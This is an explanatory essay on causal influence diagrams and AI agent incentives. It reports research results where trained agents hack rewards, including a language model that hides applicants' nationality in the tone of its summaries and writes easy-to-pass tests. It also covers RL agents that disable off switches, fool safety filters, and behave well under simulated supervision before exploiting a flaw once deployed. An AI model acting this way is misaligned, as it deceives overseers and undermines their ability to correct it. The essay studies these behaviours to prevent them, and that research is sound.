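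A small grid world illustrates the problem. In it, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by. The grid also contains two switches, which change the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent sets both to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area. With one rock and one diamond there, it receives a reward of 2 at each step, while the corrected function would never have given more than 1.

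### Three ways to cut the path

The first remedy, current-reward-function optimisation, goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. At step k the agent uses its current reward function to judge every future state, maximising the sum of R(S_t; RF_k) instead of R(S_t; RF_t). This removes the arrow from later reward functions to the rewards it currently pursues, so rewriting the function would no longer help the agent achieve its current goal.

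The drawback is that the agent may act inconsistently over time. If the user corrects the reward function, the agent may spend the afternoon removing the rocks it collected in the morning. An agent that plans for this has a reason to prevent the correction, though through a longer causal path. The later reward function determines the agent's later action, which affects the states that the present reward function evaluates. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and collects rocks.

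An agent can instead plan as if its current reward function will govern all its future actions. It then has no reason to resist or seek correction. In the grid, it neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it ends up collecting diamonds because its route takes it past the user. If the user had been standing in a far corner, the agent would have had no reason to go there.

The second remedy, model-based utility functions, addresses corrupted inputs. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard proposed computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its raw observations. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. The pictures increase a reward computed from the camera's images, but not one computed from the agent's beliefs, as long as the agent knows it taped them there.

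To cut the path, the agent also has to judge the future with its present model of the world, which again makes it inconsistent over time. One model might encode 90 per cent confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might encode it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first model would then reward the opposite behaviour. The method also requires a reward function that can interpret the agent's beliefs accurately. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that this is possible in principle, but not yet in practice.

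Uninfluenceable reward learning replaces the changeable reward function with the one the user intends, which is fixed but hidden. The user's instructions are only evidence about it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning works this way. The agent can't change what the user intends, so altering the evidence doesn't alter the reward, and the only incentive left is to make the evidence more informative. In the grid, the agent goes straight to the user to find out what to collect.

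The other two remedies lack this incentive to learn, but the incentive has its own dangers, since an agent might interrogate the user by force. The agent must also infer the intended reward without ever observing it, so it can't learn from experience how instructions relate to intentions. The designer has to specify that relationship, and if the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

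A variant avoids this inference by using the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent can estimate this function from how users normally make updates. But it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

All of these results assume that certain arrows are missing from the diagram. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if other people can read the function, because an agent might then rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Farquhar and colleagues add that several of the remedies are path-specific objectives in which the reward function is the delicate variable. These remedies therefore also need the reward function to be stable. That may be reasonable to assume for a reward function on a protected computer,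 but less so for one that learns from a user whose views shift in response to the agent's actions.

The remedies also don't help if the reward function is wrong. An agent that finds a loophole in a badly written function gains unintended reward without tampering with anything.

### A test with language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same analysis to reward hacking, the broader problem of earning high reward through behaviour the designer wouldn't want. Its method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains an agent to maximise only the reward for its next step. An overseer also rewards steps that look useful for the future, to keep the agent from being short-sighted.

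The MONA paper compares ordinary training with MONA training by drawing a CID of each and applying the rule for instrumental control incentives. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. It gains nothing by preparing a trick that would increase its reward later, though it could still gain by misleading the overseer now.

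In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The training rewarded correct tests even if they didn't cover the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. Training with MONA, using the same rewards at each step, led to lower measured reward but better code.

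In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for some applicants. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's performance didn't change.

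The protection disappeared when the researchers based approval on results. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and rewarded the summary according to how that decision turned out. The model went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, even though it was still maximising only one step of reward. In the diagram, the new approval rule restored a path from the summary, through the later decision, to the reward.

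MONA also reduces performance, because an agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues think it is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intend it for much more capable ones. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

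## Does the analysis hold for learning algorithms, repeated decisions and several agents?

The rules in *Agent Incentives* describe an optimal agent that makes one decision. A trained system gets its behaviour from a learning algorithm, which may never find the policy with the highest reward. It also usually makes many decisions, often among other agents with their own goals.

### Learning under interruption

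If a person can override a robot's actions while it is learning, the robot may learn to prevent this. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether it does depends on the learning algorithm. In earlier work, William Saunders and colleagues used a learned filter to block an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter.

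Langlois and Everitt extend the Markov decision process with a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nothing overrides the agent's choice, this is π(a | s). The function can describe a damaged motor, and because it takes the whole policy as input, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the agent's network and stops the agent if something looks dangerous.

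In the diagram, the decision is the policy, because the agent no longer fully controls its actions. An information link runs from P_A to the policy, because interruptions during training can reveal how the interruption scheme works. An agent could exploit this information by disabling its off switch or otherwise changing its surroundings, or by choosing a policy that looks harmless to the supervisor.

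For example, suppose that carrying on with a task is worth 10 to a robot. With probability 0.5 a person will interrupt it, leaving it with 0. Disabling the off switch costs 1 and rules out interruption. The robot's true prospects are therefore 5 if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables it. The algorithms differ in how they value the step after the current one:

- Q-learning updates its estimates towards R + γ max Q(S′, a′), where R is the immediate reward, γ discounts the future, and the last term is the value of the best action in the next state. This assumes that the robot will carry out that best action. Q-learning therefore compares 10 with 9 and leaves the switch alone.
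- Virtual Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of an action drawn from the robot's own policy. It also ignores overrides, and it ends up with the same comparison.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happened, including any override. It compares 5 with 9 and disables the switch. But it still assumes that nobody will modify the *current* action, so it gives the robot no reason to disguise its policy.
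- Black-box optimisation, such as an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and keeps the ones that earn the most. It takes every effect into account, so it can favour both disabling the switch and disguising the policy.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values that would be optimal if nobody modified any actions, as long as training keeps visiting every combination of state and action. For virtual Sarsa, random exploration must also decline to zero. Empirical Sarsa converges if a stable solution exists, but there may not be one. In their counterexample, a supervisor overrides an action only when the policy is certain to pick it. The action looks best until the policy always picks it and bad afterwards, so no policy is stable.

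Virtual Sarsa ignores interruptions even though it is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following. This makes it a counterexample to earlier researchers' guess that the important distinction was between on-policy algorithms and off-policy ones such as Q-learning.

### Caught in simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small environment where an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. One time in ten, it gets the task it didn't choose. Completing the task properly gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function gives 1 and 3. Before the agent starts the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

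They trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and each one reached the same policy in every run. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment:

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
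| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Real | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

The evolution strategy produced an agent that behaves well under test and exploits the flaw in the reward function once the supervisor lets it proceed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such behaviour a treacherous turn. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious. This helps in testing, but an agent that the supervisor aborts nine times in ten does no useful work.

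They also adapted two existing gridworlds. In one, an agent heading for a goal has a 50 per cent chance of being permanently interrupted unless it first presses a button that disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the route gives a small reward, but after the agent drinks it, 90 per cent of its actions are replaced by random ones, which mostly lead away from the goal.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
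|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what a designer would want in both worlds. Ignoring modifications to its actions is desirable when a person is interrupting the agent, but not when the agent is damaging itself. A designer can sometimes get both behaviours by recording the action the policy chose before the whisky altered it. Drunkenness then counts as part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid it.

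The table simplifies the gridworld results. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa switched between strategies in the off-switch world, probably because the learning rate was fixed. The paper also gives two different numbers of runs, 15 in its figures and 10 in its appendix.

Another experiment included REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more probable when high reward follows them. Three actions gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the environment favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst action and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always picked the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the two best actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work. This is a significant gap, since developers commonly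 train language models with algorithms derived from REINFORCE.

The study also implies that a CID should reflect the agent's learning algorithm as well as its environment. An analyst who diagrams only the environment would predict that every agent has a reason to disable its off switch. To predict what Q-learning does, the analyst has to leave out the arrows from P_A to the actions, because the algorithm's update rule doesn't take them into account.

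### When one decision depends on another

Repeated decisions cause a different problem, because whether an incentive exists at one decision can depend on the agent's policy at another. Carey illustrates this with a combination lock. The combination is 9, 9, and an agent enters the two digits in separate decisions, earning 1 if the lock opens. If it enters 9 first, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit. If it enters 8 first, the second digit no longer matters, so it has no such incentive.

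Carey distinguishes four versions of an incentive, which from strongest to weakest exist under every policy, every optimal policy, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy, optimal or not. An analyst can test for a response, instrumental control or impact incentive by treating the agent's other decisions as chance nodes and applying the single-decision rule. If the rule excludes the incentive, none of the four versions can occur. If the rule allows it, only the weakest version is guaranteed to be possible.

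*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proves that deleting useless information links one at a time also identifies which observations can have value when there are several decisions, provided the diagram meets a condition called solubility. An observation of a chance variable can have value for a decision exactly when its link remains after the deletions.

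Solubility means that the agent can work out the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed at earlier ones. Formally, give every decision D_i an extra parent Π_i that stands for its rule. The diagram is soluble if some ordering of the decisions satisfies

Π_j ⊥ U(D_i) | Pa_{D_i} ∪ {D_i} for every j < i

where U(D_i) is the set of utilities downstream of D_i. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions always meets this condition. An agent that writes itself a note in code and then forgets the code doesn't, because the meaning of the note depends on the rule it used to write it.

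Researchers have known since 2000 that the deletion procedure is safe. Completeness was harder to prove, because the models used to prove it for one decision can fail for two. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 if its final action matches a coin. The agent could observe the coin at an early decision and pass the result on, but it doesn't need to if it can also observe the coin at a later decision.

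Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this problem by giving the later decision its own task. At that point, the agent must name the position and value of one bit in a hidden random string, and it sees only the bit at the position it selected in the early decision. To be sure of answering correctly, it has to name that position, which reveals its early choice. The model can then award an extra 1 if that choice matched the coin. The agent can get the full 2 every time only if it sees the coin before making the early decision.

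The theorem covers a system that receives a person's suggestion before each of many actions, and shows that every suggestion can be valuable to the system. The theorem doesn't cover an agent's memory of its own decisions. An agent that can fix its first decision in advance gains nothing by remembering it, even though the graph suggests that it might.

Without solubility, there is still no complete rule for when an observation can matter to a decision. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) proves that some conditions in an existing test are necessary, so an observation can matter when they fail. Carey's thesis explains what blocks a full proof. An agent that loses access to a fact can sometimes spread it across two of its other decisions and recover it later by comparing them, so a model meant to make the observation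 indispensable fails to do so.

### A store and its customer

A multi-agent causal influence diagram (MACID) assigns each decision and utility to an agent. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) builds on earlier diagrams by Daphne Koller and Brian Milch and connects them to game trees, the usual way of drawing games that unfold over time.

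Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference between a MACID and a game tree in the 2021 post with a store and a customer. The store knows whether it is overstocked and chooses full or half price. The customer knows the price and how much they want the product, and decides whether to buy. The MACID has six nodes: stock, keenness, and a decision and a utility for each side. A game tree with two possibilities each for stock, keenness, price and purchase has 16 endings.

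The post gives no payoffs, so suppose the prices are 10 and 5. A keen customer values the product at 12 and any other customer at 7, and 60 per cent of customers are keen. If an overstocked store doesn't make a sale, it pays 3 in extra rent. Keen customers gain from buying at either price, and the others gain only at half price. The store's expected profits are then:

| | Full price | Half price |
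|---|---|---|
| Normal stock | 6 | 5 |
| Overstocked | 4.8 | 5 |

The store should charge full price unless it is overstocked. But a keen customer might threaten to buy only at half price. If the store believes this, it expects no sales at full price and always charges half price, which is 5. The customer then gets a surplus of 7 and never has to carry out the threat. Neither side can do better by changing only its own policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

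But the threat isn't credible, because a keen customer who faced the full price would gain 2 by buying and nothing by walking away. Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring subgame perfection, which means the policies must form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that players can solve separately.

In the MACID, the customer's decision is one of these parts. The customer needs to know the price and their own keenness, but not the store's stock or its pricing policy. The diagram shows this because no arrow runs from stock to the customer's utility. Solving this part first shows that keen customers buy at full price, which eliminates the threat.

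If a subgame in a game tree contains one situation, it must also contain every other situation that the player can't tell apart from it. The customer can't tell whether a full price comes from an overstocked store, so no smaller branch contains everything the customer might be facing. Starting the tree with keenness doesn't create a smaller subgame either, because the store can't see keenness. The tree's only subgame is therefore the whole game, so the equilibrium with the empty threat passes the test.

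Hammond and colleagues prove that every subgame perfect equilibrium of a MACID corresponds to one in the equivalent tree, but not the reverse. In a comment on the post, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked whether a MACID always has a subgame perfect equilibrium. The reply was that it does if each agent can coordinate its decisions using a shared random bit, but not always if the agent must randomise each decision independently. Independent randomisation is enough when agents remember their past observations and decisions, or under the weaker condition of sufficient recall, which is another name for solubility.

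Sometimes no smaller part of a game can be analysed separately. Hammond and colleagues describe a hiring algorithm that has data on whether an applicant went to university but not on whether they are hard-working. The algorithm's best response to a degree depends on which kinds of people choose to study, and an applicant's best choice depends on how the algorithm treats degrees.

For such games they adapt another test, which an equilibrium passes if each player's policy remains a best response when the other players occasionally make mistakes. In their example of two governments deciding whether to launch cyberattacks, mutual attack and mutual restraint are both Nash equilibria, but only mutual attack passes the test.

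This work covers the game theory but doesn't yet give rules for incentives among several agents. Carey warns that the single-agent rules could both allow incentives that never arise and miss some that do. The first error is possible because a rival who plays an equilibrium strategy behaves in a restricted way. The second is possible because, if other players can observe an agent's policy and respond to it, the policy can have effects through paths that the graph doesn't show.

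The simulation experiment has this structure, since the supervisor reacts to what the agent *would* do. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents such cases by adding nodes for policies and for the other mechanisms that determine each variable. Its example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor decides whether to put money in a box based on its forecast of the agent's choice.

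### Does a real system fit the diagram?

The analysis so far assumes that the analyst knows which variables are decisions and which are utilities. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of graph to identify them by experiment. Suppose someone rewires the bedroom heater so that switching it on cools the room. A simple thermostat would operate the switch as before, but a controller that learns from reward would do the opposite if it had the chance to retrain. The switch counts as a decision for the learning controller because the controller's policy adapts to the consequences of its actions.

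A similar test identifies utilities. The controller's policy also changes if someone alters how comfort affects the reward, or how comfort is scored. The controller responds to the room's comfort only because comfort affects the reward, but responds to the reward for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues call this second kind of influence a terminal edge. Their procedure labels a variable a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism, and a decision if one enters it.

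This gives the labels an experimental meaning, which they lacked in the earlier papers. It requires the system to adapt to each change, which may mean retraining it many times. Carey adds that the answer still depends on which variables the analyst treats as mechanisms and which as ordinary parts of the world.

He acknowledges that the incentive concepts had seen little practical use by 2024. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, a designer needs either the system's own causal model of the manipulation or data on how users' preferences would develop naturally. Most leading AI systems don't use explicit causal models, and the data can be expensive.

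Jonathan Richens and Everitt offered some hope in 2024 by proving that an agent must have learned the causal structure of its environment if it performs well under a sufficiently wide range of changes to that environment. Carey replies that real systems don't adapt to every change, and that what they learn may be spread across millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or edit it. The theorem also covers only the effects of interventions, whereas measuring the strength of a response or instrumental control incentive requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

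A graph doesn't show whether an incentive to manipulate is slight or overwhelming, so Carey recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts only where they help. His example is a chatbot that earns reward for keeping people talking. It might persuade a user not to leave, or it might open a new window after the user tells it to stop. He and Everitt prove that such a system benefits the user if it obeys shutdown requests, if shutting it down does no harm on average, and if the user asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse. Obedience alone isn't enough because the last condition depends on what the user knows.

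The publications that the Causal Incentives Working Group lists for 2023 and 2024 fit this advice. Most define concepts such as deception, intention and human control, and few offer new rules for reading graphs.

The diagrams also have a new use in language-model agents. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has the agent draw a CID of its task before acting, with separate functions to build and check the diagram. The agent consults the diagram when it acts, revises it based on what happens, and repeats the process. For example, an agent about to post a message online might add a node for whether the text reveals somebody's password, and notice a harm that the instruction didn't mention.

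A person can also inspect the written diagram. But it is a reasoning aid, and the theorems about incentives don't guarantee that it is right. They apply to the objective that training gave the model, which may differ from the one the model writes down. If the model leaves out an arrow, a plan that follows the diagram perfectly can still cause the harm the diagram was meant to prevent.
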